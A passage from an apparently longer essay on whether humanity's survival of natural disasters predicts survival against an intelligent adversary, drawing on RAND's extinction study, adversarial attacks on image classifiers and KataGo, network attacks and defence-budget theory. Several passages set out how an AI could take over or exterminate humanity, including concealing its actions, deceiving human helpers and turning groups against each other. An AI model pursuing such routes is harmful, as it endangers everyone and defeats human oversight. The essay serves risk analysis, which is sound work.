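Khosrowi raises a more serious difficulty. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. It is harder to predict the effect of something that has not yet happened. Khosrowi argues that for such predictions, numerical data from the target population cannot show whether the two cases are similar enough, and recommends considering qualitative evidence as well. No adversary has yet tried to exterminate humanity, so any judgement about such an attempt rests mostly on reasoning about mechanisms.

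That reasoning has to allow for a trait becoming useless or harmful, as well as weaker. Khosrowi gives the example of extra lessons, which may help pupils in one school but harm them in another where classmates look down on those who need help. A trait that protects against droughts could likewise be useless against an enemy, or even be something the enemy can exploit.

### Could an opponent get round each trait?

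Research on animals suggests that some protective traits work against many threats and others do not. Theory predicts that species are less likely to go extinct if they have large populations, live across wide ranges and can move easily. But *Identifying species traits that predict vulnerability to climate change* notes that the traits that actually predict decline vary widely with context.

*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* fitted separate models for separate threats. A small range and a large brain were each associated with higher extinction risk, both across all threats together and in the models for farming and hunting, even though many people would expect a large brain to help an animal cope with change. The link between brain size and risk may not be causal, but it is a reason not to assume that intelligence protects a species from a more capable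 one.

Looking only at survivors can also hide which traits affect survival. *Human Population Density and Extinction Risk in the World's Carnivores* found that position in the food chain did not predict extinction risk among the carnivores most exposed to people, possibly because the top predators had already disappeared from crowded regions.

For humans, the most detailed study of these protections is RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. In passages quoted by the website The Sociable, RAND concludes that extinction is not plausible in any of these scenarios unless an actor intentionally seeks it, and that such an actor would still face significant constraints. This is good evidence that humanity's traits protect it well against accidents, but it doesn't show how well they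 would protect it against a capable enemy.

A large population is a defence against any single catastrophe. RAND's Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. For most of human history the population was a thousand times smaller, and the same pathogen would have left about 800.

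A large population is a weaker defence against repeated attacks. A second attack as deadly as the first would reduce 800,000 survivors to 80. An opponent might also combine methods, as the RAND report notes, so that no single one had to kill nearly everyone. But follow-up attacks require an opponent that can keep operating after the society around it has collapsed, and a large population makes it much harder to succeed without that ability.

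Vermeer's team judged that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people live in too many places to target. For pathogens, the team judged that the main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening.

An opponent could overcome dispersal by hunting down each group or by changing something that every group depends on. Vermeer's team thought the second approach possible in principle. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The opponent would have to produce them without anyone stopping it, so dispersal still forces it into a very large project that people could notice.

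Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the size of the project would not matter once humans had lost control, because an AI could take as long as it needed. If so, dispersal helps mainly while people can still use the extra time it gives them.

People can eat a wide variety of foods, which helps when one crop or prey animal fails. But nearly all their food depends on plants, so a varied diet would not protect them from an attack on plants in general. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports concerns about pathogens aimed at food sources. In 2024, a group of biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They warned that these bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of plants, animals and people.

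Most people also rely on a much narrower range of foods than humans can eat. One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, largely through crop failure, although another team's model of a nuclear exchange produces less soot and milder effects. A varied diet protects the species better than it protects most of its members, but that may be enough to avoid extinction as long as some wild food remains.

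Written knowledge lets people prepare for hazards that none of them has seen, but an opponent could read it too and plan around their preparations.

An intelligent adversary could also try to act before anyone knew about the threat. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario in which a disease with a long incubation period spreads to most of humanity before causing symptoms. Knowledge would still help the people who escaped infection, and it might allow the others to develop a treatment in time. But people facing an opponent that also learns need to find things out as fast as it does, whereas against a volcano they need only know enough. This makes the ability to learn the hardest trait to extrapolate from the record of natural catastrophes.

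Groups that share food and warnings recover better from disasters. If the threat is an AI system, refusing to cooperate with it could matter just as much. According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity: the goal of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help it and conceal its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. People could deny it the second and third by refusing to help.

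But an opponent could try to exploit human cooperation. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI in control could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It cites historical genocides as proof that a power controlling a population can destroy it with simple technology. The perpetrators of those genocides, however, expected to survive. An AI that relied on human helpers would have to deceive them to the end or have machines that could replace them.

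## How much worse is aimed harm than random harm?

An opponent's simplest advantage over an eruption is that it can choose where to strike. It has this advantage even if it strikes only once and never adapts to the defence.

Suppose a system has 100 weak points. A blow to any of 99 of them succeeds with probability 0.001, and a blow to the last one succeeds with probability 0.5. A blow that lands at random then succeeds with probability

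(99 × 0.001 + 0.5) / 100 = 0.00599

or about 0.6%. The system has a 0.55 chance of surviving 100 random blows. But a single blow aimed at the worst point succeeds half the time, which makes it about 83 times as dangerous as a random one.

Surviving those 100 blows is poor evidence that the bad point does not exist. A system whose points all gave way with probability 0.001 would survive them with probability 0.90, which is not much higher than the 0.55 for the system with the bad point. Someone who started with even odds between the two systems should still think there is a 38% chance that the bad point exists. After 1,000 survived blows, that chance would drop below 1%, because several blows would almost certainly have landed on the bad point. So a long record can rule out a weakness that random harm sometimes reaches, but not one that only a deliberate act can reach.

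Aiming helps only because some points are more vulnerable than others. If a blow had the same 0.6% chance of success at every point, choosing the target would gain nothing. An opponent also doesn't need to know exactly which point is most vulnerable. If it knew only that the point was one of a certain ten, and struck one of those at random, it would succeed about 5% of the time, more than eight times as often as if it chose from all the points at random.

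### Random noise and worst-case changes

Research on image classifiers, which are programs that assign images to categories such as "cat" or "dog", has measured the gap between aimed and random harm. Carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer even when people can hardly see them. Random noise has to be much stronger to do the same.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) works out the difference between aimed and random changes for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and chooses a category by whether the total is above a threshold. An image made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and the classifier splits that space in two with a flat boundary. If the image is at a distance r from the boundary, the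 smallest change that reaches the boundary goes straight towards it and has length r.

Random noise moves the image in a random direction. We can split a step of length 1 into d components at right angles to each other, with one pointing straight at the boundary. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the components add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d, and the component that points at the boundary is typically about 1/√d in size. The rest of the step runs parallel to the boundary and brings the image no closer to it. To cover the distance r, the noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case change.

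A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The square root of that is about 388.

The factor depends on how often the noise has to succeed. For noise that changes the answer 1% of the time, the theorem bounds it between 0.31√d and 1.07√d, or between 119 and 414 for this image. In the paper's test of a linear classifier on handwritten 4s and 5s, with each image scaled to a length of 1, a worst-case change needed an average length of only 0.08 to change the answer. Random noise needed 0.97 to change it 1% of the time, even though the nearest example of the other digit was only 0.72 away on average.

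### Attackers with partial knowledge

Finding the worst-case change requires full knowledge of the classifier, which a real attacker may not have. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) therefore studies an intermediate case, in which the attacker finds the best change available within m randomly chosen dimensions.

The derivation is nearly the same. The direction that points straight at the boundary has d components, and the attacker can use m of them. Their squares add up to about m/d, so the attacker's best step covers only √(m/d) of its length towards the boundary. The change must therefore be √(d/m) times as large as the worst-case change. For the image with 150,528 values:

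| Dimensions the attacker can use | Size of change needed, compared with the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 (random noise) | 388 times |
| 10 | 123 times |
| 1,505 (1% of the total) | 10 times |
| 37,632 (a quarter) | 2 times |
| 150,528 (all) | the same |

An attacker who can use just 1% of an image's dimensions can change a classifier's answer with a change about 39 times smaller than the random noise needed to do the same. In one demonstration, the researchers changed the answer by hiding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, which looked the same as before. They could use only about one dimension for every 228 in the image.

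The formula also holds approximately for neural networks, which are not linear, if their boundaries are nearly flat. The researchers checked it on four networks, and the average change needed was within 10% of the prediction, even when the attacker could use only 1% of the dimensions.

The formula is limited as a model of partial knowledge because real opponents study the parts of their target that seem most likely to matter, rather than random parts. They might therefore do better than the formula predicts, or worse if the defender has hidden those parts.

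### Networks and their hubs

In the example of the 100 weak points, one point was far worse than the others. Some networks have a similar structure. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. The other was "scale-free", meaning that most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many.

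Removing the most connected 5% of the scale-free network's nodes doubled the average shortest path between the remaining nodes, while removing 5% at random left it unchanged. The scale-free network broke into small pieces after losing the most connected 18% of its nodes. The evenly linked network broke up after losing about 28%, and it made little difference whether the nodes were chosen at random or by their number of links.

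They found the same pattern in a map of 6,209 nodes of the Internet. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average path length between nodes, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network broke into disconnected pieces when about 3% of the nodes were removed this way. A sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages did so when the most connected 6.7% were removed.

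Mathematical work supported the result for networks that grow or link up at random. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* derived their tolerance of random losses, and Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived their vulnerability to the loss of a small fraction of hubs in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*. *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* corrected the second calculation, which had overstated the networks' resistance to attack. According to *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, the attacker needs very little knowledge, because even a slight tendency to hit well-connected nodes can destroy such a network after comparatively few removals.

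But the Internet's physical network does not have this weakness to the loss of hubs. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, pointed out that the number of links each node has does not determine where in the network the hubs are. They drew several networks with the same link counts. In one, the hubs were at the centre, and removing them was disastrous. In another, modelled on the backbone of a US academic network, the most connected routers were at the edges, where losing one would cut off only local users.

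Engineers have good reason to build the second kind. A router can handle a few fast connections or many slow ones, so a central hub would be a bottleneck. The engineered network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs. It also withstood the loss of its most important routers, and even after heavy damage it performed better than the other network intact.

Not everyone knows about this correction. In *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”*, Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019) found that the original claims had been cited more than 10,000 times and had not been retracted.

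The map that Albert and colleagues used showed connections between service providers, not between routers. *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models* also found the provider map extremely fragile when an attack removes nodes, but *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* argues that such maps leave out how the Internet detects a broken route and redirects traffic.

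Doyle and colleagues think the Internet's real weakness is parts that keep working but do the wrong thing. Worms, viruses and floods of junk traffic cause such failures by exploiting the mechanisms that make the network robust. The network copes well when parts stop working, whether by accident or attack. So protection against accidental losses can also work against deliberate ones, but an opponent may have options other than causing losses.

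### Systems tuned to familiar disturbances

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* offers a theory of why a system that copes very well with familiar trouble can be fragile in other ways. Their model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after a spark, given where sparks usually fall.

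Planting at random works while the forest is thin. Above a critical density, most of the trees join into one huge cluster, and a single spark can destroy nearly everything. A planner can do much better by adding trees one at a time, each where it most improves the expected result. After a spark, more than 90% of the squares then still hold a tree, on average.

The planner does this by putting most firebreaks where sparks are common and leaving large unbroken blocks of trees where sparks are rare. This makes the forest vulnerable to changes the planner did not allow for. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through. If sparks begin to fall evenly across the grid, large fires can become more common than small ones.

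An arsonist could light the largest block. Past fires would give little warning of this danger, since few sparks had landed there. The weak point in the earlier example was assumed, whereas this one results from adapting to the hazards on record.

Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in power grids, computer networks and living things. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) applies the theory to organisms that tolerate large changes in their surroundings but die easily when a pathogen or toxin damages the system that regulates their bodies.

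It is unclear how well this theory describes humanity. Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system, and they note that a planner can make a forest safer against surprises by accepting a lower yield. Early humans lived in many environments and ate many foods, so they do not seem to have been finely tuned to one set of hazards. The theory seems to fit modern supply chains better, because companies design them to be efficient under normal conditions.

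### Evidence that the two kinds of robustness go together

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that robustness to random harm is closely connected to robustness against an opponent, although the first has so far looked like a poor guide to the second. If a classifier fails even rarely when random noise is added to an image, then, because the space of images has many dimensions, there must be an image close to the original that it gets wrong.

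For a linear classifier, the share of noisy images it gets wrong exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise then has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong, the nearest error must be 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.23. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks came close to this prediction.

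Robustness to noise is therefore some evidence of robustness to worst-case changes. But the same formula implies that the second kind improves much more slowly than the first:

| Noisy images misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

Making random failures 10,000 times rarer only doubles the size of the change an attacker needs. If anything similar is true of species, a very low rate of natural extinction is some evidence that a species could survive an intelligent adversary, but much weaker evidence than one would expect from the rate alone.

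A better design cannot fully avoid this. A theorem about the geometry of random noise shows that if any classifier gets 1% of these noisy versions of an image wrong, at least half of them are within 0.23 of an error. This holds even when the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, which is the shape that keeps errors farthest away.

Ford and colleagues also found that training networks on worst-case changes made them better at handling noise, and that training on noise made them moderately better at resisting worst-case changes. Several published defences that had failed against attackers also failed to help with noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness.

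However, both kinds of training made networks worse at recognising images with two passive disturbances, simulated fog and altered contrast. On the most severe contrast change, an ordinary network was 85% accurate, while one trained on worst-case changes was only 55% accurate. Surviving several hazards therefore does not guarantee surviving the next, even when no adversary chooses it.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides more support for a link. In a simple visual task with practically unlimited training data, a network's ordinary mistakes were mostly on images that were near the true dividing line between categories and that people also found difficult. An attacker could find mistakes almost everywhere, including on easy images. Training with random noise removed about 90% of the mistakes an attacker could find, and most of the rest were on difficult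 images.

This is encouraging for anyone who relies on the survival record, because it suggests that exposure to random harm can remove many weak points that an opponent would otherwise exploit. But training corrected the network after each of a huge number of failures. Human populations may have learned from regional disasters in a similar way, though from far fewer of them.

### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

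Researchers have worked hard on this problem for years without solving it. *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines how much ordinary accuracy classifiers lose when they are made more robust, uses 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 for just one standard set of small images.

The best-defended models still lose a good deal of accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a range of robust classifiers on 1,000 photographs. One typical model correctly identified 75% of the originals, but only 54% after an attack that changed each colour value by no more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

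Vision models resist attacks better as they grow and train on more data, but the improvement is slow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models and found that ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3 percentage points, while making the model ten times larger lowered it by about 13 points. People did better than every model, but the study left out attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find the most damaging change, and these attacks are often the strongest. Nobody can run such an attack on a human brain, so people's better results may partly reflect how hard they are to study.

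### From images and networks to a species

The damage from random harm depends on a system's average weakness, while an opponent can aim at the worst weakness it can find and reach. This is as true of a species as of a classifier, but the figure of 388 can't be applied to humanity, because nobody knows how many dimensions our vulnerability has or whether anything like a flat boundary separates survival from extinction.

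Natural hazards also don't push in random directions. Cold, drought and disease have threatened humans in the same few ways again and again. The survival record is therefore better evidence about surviving those threats than the theorem suggests, and worse evidence about surviving threats that rarely or never occur in nature.

The theorem also assumes that a change of a given size is equally easy in every direction, but the most damaging attack may be the hardest to carry out, as with the industrial gases in the RAND study. An attacker can also test a copy of a classifier millions of times in private, whereas an opponent with only one attempt at causing human extinction could test only parts of its plan beforehand, such as the effect of a pathogen on animals.

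The biggest difference is that a classifier fails when it misclassifies a single image, while a species goes extinct only when every group dies. Suppose humanity consisted of 20 separate groups, and an attack had a 50% chance of killing each one. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of extinction would be about one in a million. If all the groups had the same weakness, so that they lived or died together, it would be 50%. Even a one-in-ten chance that they shared a weakness would put the risk at about 5%.

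The network results are therefore better evidence about collapse than about extinction. Destroying ports, power stations or data centres could do enormous damage to societies that rely on them, but herders who use none of these could carry on.

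## What changes when the threat responds to the defence?

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared nature to a devil that is hard to understand but does not cheat. Once a physicist has worked out how nature behaves, it does not change its behaviour to confuse the next physicist. Good poker players, by contrast, hide their strategy, bluff, and change strategy when they suspect that someone has worked it out.

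Wiener concluded that scientists' work depends on their best moments, while chess players' results depend more on their worst. A physicist can fail for a year and then make a lasting discovery in a week, but a chess player who plays well for forty moves can still lose on the forty-first. People facing droughts are like the physicist, as long as they don't die out first, because what works in one drought tends to work in the next, but their worst moments matter more when they face an opponent.

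### Where to spend on defence

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how a government should divide a limited budget among several sites it wants to protect. If chance determines which site is hit, the government should spend where the money reduces expected damage most, but if a strategic attacker chooses the site, the government should spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable one. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

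For example, suppose a disaster would do damage of 100 at site A and 80 at site B. Each unit of spending reduces the damage by 2 at A or by 1 at B, and the budget is 20 units. A storm is equally likely to hit either site, while a strategist sees the defences and attacks the site where the damage would be greater.

| Plan | Spent on A | Spent on B | Expected damage from a storm | Damage from a strategist |
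|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Everything on A | 20 | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| In proportion to possible losses | 11.1 | 8.9 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| Balanced | 13.3 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Putting all 20 units on A is best against storms, because each unit prevents twice as much damage there as at B. But the first 10 units already reduce the damage at A to 80, the same as at B. The other 10 prevent no further damage from a strategist, who now attacks B. Under the balanced plan, a strategist gains nothing by switching sites.

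A government that had faced only storms would have good evidence that spending on A works and no reason to expect half of it to be useless against an attacker. A defence that blocks one way of killing people is worth less against an opponent with others. A defence that reduces the damage from every kind of attack keeps more of its value, because the opponent cannot avoid it by switching. Wide dispersal partly does this, which is one reason to expect some of humanity's robustness to natural catastrophes to carry over to intelligent adversaries.

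Governments often don't know which kind of threat they face. In 2007, Zhuang and Bier studied how to balance protection against terrorism and natural disasters. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) cite that work among several studies in which the best defence against one may differ significantly from the best defence against the other. Their own model has an attacker who might be strategic or might choose targets without regard to the defences, just as a storm's path doesn't depend on them.

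In the two-site example, let q be the probability that the threat is a strategist. Putting everything on A gives expected damage of 70 + 10q. The balanced plan always gives 73.3, so it is better whenever q is above one third. Shan and Zhuang found a similar pattern using data on 47 US urban areas and a federal security budget of $675 million. Plans that assumed a strategic attacker were generally better even when the attacker was much more likely to be non-strategic than strategic.

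In the two-site example, wrongly preparing for a storm loses 6.7, about twice the 3.3 lost by wrongly preparing for a strategist. So someone who thinks an AI system would probably not behave as an adversary can still have good reason to prepare for one that does. How much to spend would depend on the actual losses from each mistake, which are much harder to estimate for human extinction than for two sites.

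### When past attacks mislead

Analysts often estimate the risk from terrorism by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and the damage it would do. Engineers have long used similar calculations for accidents. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security for relying on such methods to assess bioterrorism. The committee wanted models that treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the country's defences.

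*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends the use of probabilities. Analysts can start from current defences and what they know about terrorists' intentions and capabilities, then revise their estimates after each new defence. They can rarely tell whether terrorists have noticed a defence, so Ezell and colleagues suggest showing officials both the original and revised estimates.

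Avoiding numbers also has dangers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked the others what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that estimating how likely an attack is can change how likely it is. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too difficult. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead always chose the top-ranked attack, any ranking would correctly predict the attack, even one produced at random.

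Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or reduce the deaths from both plans to 200,000 each.

An attacker with no further information would choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B, which has a 60% chance of working, will work. If it won't, the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Defending only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both would save 576,000. A defender who concentrated on B would have the right probabilities for the two plans but would have overlooked what the attacker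 could learn.

Brown and Cox also give an example in which the history of attacks points to the wrong defence:

| Attackers | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B is easier for both groups, but in the bottom row plan A seems four times as likely to succeed, because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. A defender who saw only that row would protect against A. If this pushed attackers towards B, the success rate of each group would roughly double. A record of eruptions does not have this problem, because the strongest eruptions are not aimed at particular towns.

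Quiet periods are also ambiguous when the threat can choose when to strike. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. A century without an eruption is some evidence that eruptions are rare, but an attacker might have spent that century waiting for a good opportunity.

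Past frequencies alone do not show how an attacker will respond to a new defence. Ezell and colleagues are right that probabilities can be revised, and Brown and Cox do not reject all use of them. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that hold up whatever the attacker might know.

### Learning from an opponent that remembers

Perhaps people could learn how an adversary behaves, as they learned to live with droughts. Computer scientists have studied when this is possible. In their models, a learner chooses an action in each round and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The usual measure of success is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have suffered by taking the best single action in every round, had everything else happened the same way. If the average regret per round falls towards zero, the learner eventually does about as well as if it had known that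 action from the start.

This measure makes sense for a passive hazard, because planting a different crop last year would not have changed the rainfall. But an adversary might have behaved differently if the learner had, so the comparison may describe a situation that could never have happened. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) therefore proposed policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have suffered by playing the best single action throughout, including how the adversary would have responded to that action.

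No learner can guarantee that its average policy regret falls towards zero against an adversary with unlimited memory, and the proof requires the learner to make only one mistake. Suppose a trader must take one of two roads every day for 1,000 days, and tosses a coin to choose the road for the first day. Nothing happens that day. If the trader took the west road, bandits never appear, but if the trader took the east road, they take a toll of 1 on every later day, whichever road the trader uses.

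The trader's expected loss is half of 999, or 499.5, while a trader who always took the west road would lose nothing. The average policy regret is therefore about 0.5 a day, and it would stay there however long the journeys continued. Ordinary regret, the usual measure, is zero because from the second day on the loss is the same on both roads.

A cleverer method of choosing roads would not help, because every method must begin with some action and the adversary could be one that punishes it. Even a method that picks its first move at random from ten options gives at least one of them a probability of 10% or more, so its expected loss keeps growing if the adversary punishes that option.

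The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that learning fails against every adversary. It also applies to threats that have no mind. A traveller who walks off a cliff on the first day suffers permanent harm, and extinction is irreversible whether an asteroid or an enemy causes it. An intelligent adversary is worse than a cliff because it can study where people walk and set its trap there.

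If the adversary remembers only a limited number of past moves, learning becomes possible again. Suppose the bandits remember ten days. The trader can keep to each road for 100 days at a time and judge it by the average toll. Only the tolls in the first ten days of each block then depend on roads chosen before it. Arora and colleagues show that many ordinary learning methods can achieve vanishing policy regret this way, but they learn more slowly. For a standard problem with a fixed set of options, cutting the average regret by a factor of ten takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, rather than 100 times under the ordinary measure.

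Much of human prehistory was closer to this forgiving case. A bad harvest or a failed migration could destroy one group, but others could recover and try something else.

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that copies the calculations of a popular learning algorithm. In each round, it assigns the highest loss to the options the algorithm is most likely to choose. The algorithm ends up choosing at random and keeps losing, although it would have lost far less by sticking to any one option. Running a copy of the defender is one of the most useful things an opponent can do, as researchers later showed with the game of Go.

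### Beating programs that are better than any human

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how it would play in any position, but had no access to its internal workings.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the formal scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

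Researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired version of the Go program KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won about 96% of games against the repaired version at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much before each move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against the original version. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

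Both attackers lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudges. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the bot almost certain to win.

By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, had a two-stone head start in July 2026 when he became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

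KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The old attacker stopped winning, but after more training against the new versions, it won 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three defences that were more thorough.

To test the first defence, researchers used later versions of KataGo that had trained for longer on examples of the attack. A retrained attacker won up to 92% of games with a slight variation on the old method. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot win them back.

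In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the defender. The final defender could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the next attacker trained against it won 42% of games even when the defender searched very deeply, and a separately trained attacker won 81% when the defender searched less. That separate attacker had not trained against the intermediate versions of the defender and used less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

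For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the ring attack still worked.

The defences helped somewhat, since attacks on the retrained programs generally needed more computing power and won less often when the defender searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could raise the computing power needed to exploit KataGo to an impractical level. But the program learned to stop particular ring attacks without learning the general idea, which people can easily teach a beginner.

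Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from how KataGo learns. It plays against itself, so it mostly meets opponents with its own habits and blind spots. Millions of these games made it superhuman against ordinary players but taught it little about the ring attack. Humanity's survival record is similar because it is long but contains only the hazards that happened to occur.

A more recent result suggests that the problem extends beyond Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared programs that play a card game. Closely matched programs could differ by 28 percentage points in how well they did against an opponent trained to exploit them. Here too, strength against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to strength against an adaptive one, although the size of the gap is uncertain because the result comes from a single training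 run for each program.

These experiments strongly favoured the attackers. As with the image classifiers, the attackers could practise on a copy without penalty and needed only one blunder by the target to win. Neither would be true of an attempt at human extinction. KataGo also could not change its play while they practised, whereas people under attack would notice and change their behaviour.

The results also give some reason for hope, because the weaker player won. An AI system that is better than people at almost everything might still have flaws people could exploit. But the researchers found the ring attack using a copy of KataGo and computation equivalent to about 2,200 days on a single graphics chip. To find such flaws in a dangerous AI system, people would need similar access to it and enough time to test it before it could act against them.

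### What people can do to an adversary but not to a volcano

An opponent that responds to defences can also respond by giving up. Suppose an attacker would expect to lose 50 by attacking either site in the earlier example, counting the risk of capture. If the defender spent a little over 55 units, 25 of them on A and the rest on B, the damage at each site would fall below 50 and a rational attacker would not attack. A storm would still do nearly 50 of damage.

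A defence can be more valuable against an adversary than against nature because it can deter the adversary from attacking. For example, Ezell and colleagues write that analysts expect equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles to discourage terrorists from trying to use such missiles. Brown and Cox recommend that defenders reveal credible information about their countermeasures to deter attacks, and note that this cannot prevent random failures.

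Revealing information about a defence can backfire, however, because it deters attackers only if it shows them that the defence is good. If the attacker in Brown and Cox's example could find out in advance whether each plan would work, there would be a 28% chance that neither would, and the attacker would stay at home. But the chance of a successful attack would rise from 60% to 72%, because the attacker would no longer waste an attempt on a plan that was going to fail.

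People can also deceive an adversary that studies their defences, whereas a false map of flood defences has no effect on a river. The attacker who always chooses the middle of five ranked plans is dangerous to a defender who believes the ranking. But a defender who knows the rule could publish a false ranking and prepare for whichever plan was in the middle.

Attacks usually take preparation, which gives people a chance to catch the attacker. Shan and Zhuang cite research on how undercover agents infiltrate terrorist plots, and a finding that insurgents survive government attacks more easily when the government has poor intelligence. A volcano may also give warning before it erupts, but people can only respond by leaving.

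Two sides can bargain only if their interests are not completely opposed, because if one gained exactly what the other lost, they would have nothing to trade. Most real conflicts are less extreme, since fighting harms both sides and each often wants something that is easier to get by agreement than by force. An opponent whose only goal was to kill everyone would have no reason to accept a deal, although it might pretend to.

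All four methods work less well against a stronger adversary. People cannot deter an opponent they cannot hurt or stop, and they will struggle to deceive or catch one that understands them better than they understand it. An adversary will keep a bargain only while it needs something from them or fears the consequences of breaking the bargain. These methods, which people cannot use against a volcano, are therefore most effective early on, before the adversary can survive and act without human help.

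## Did species that survived ice ages and eruptions also survive new predators?

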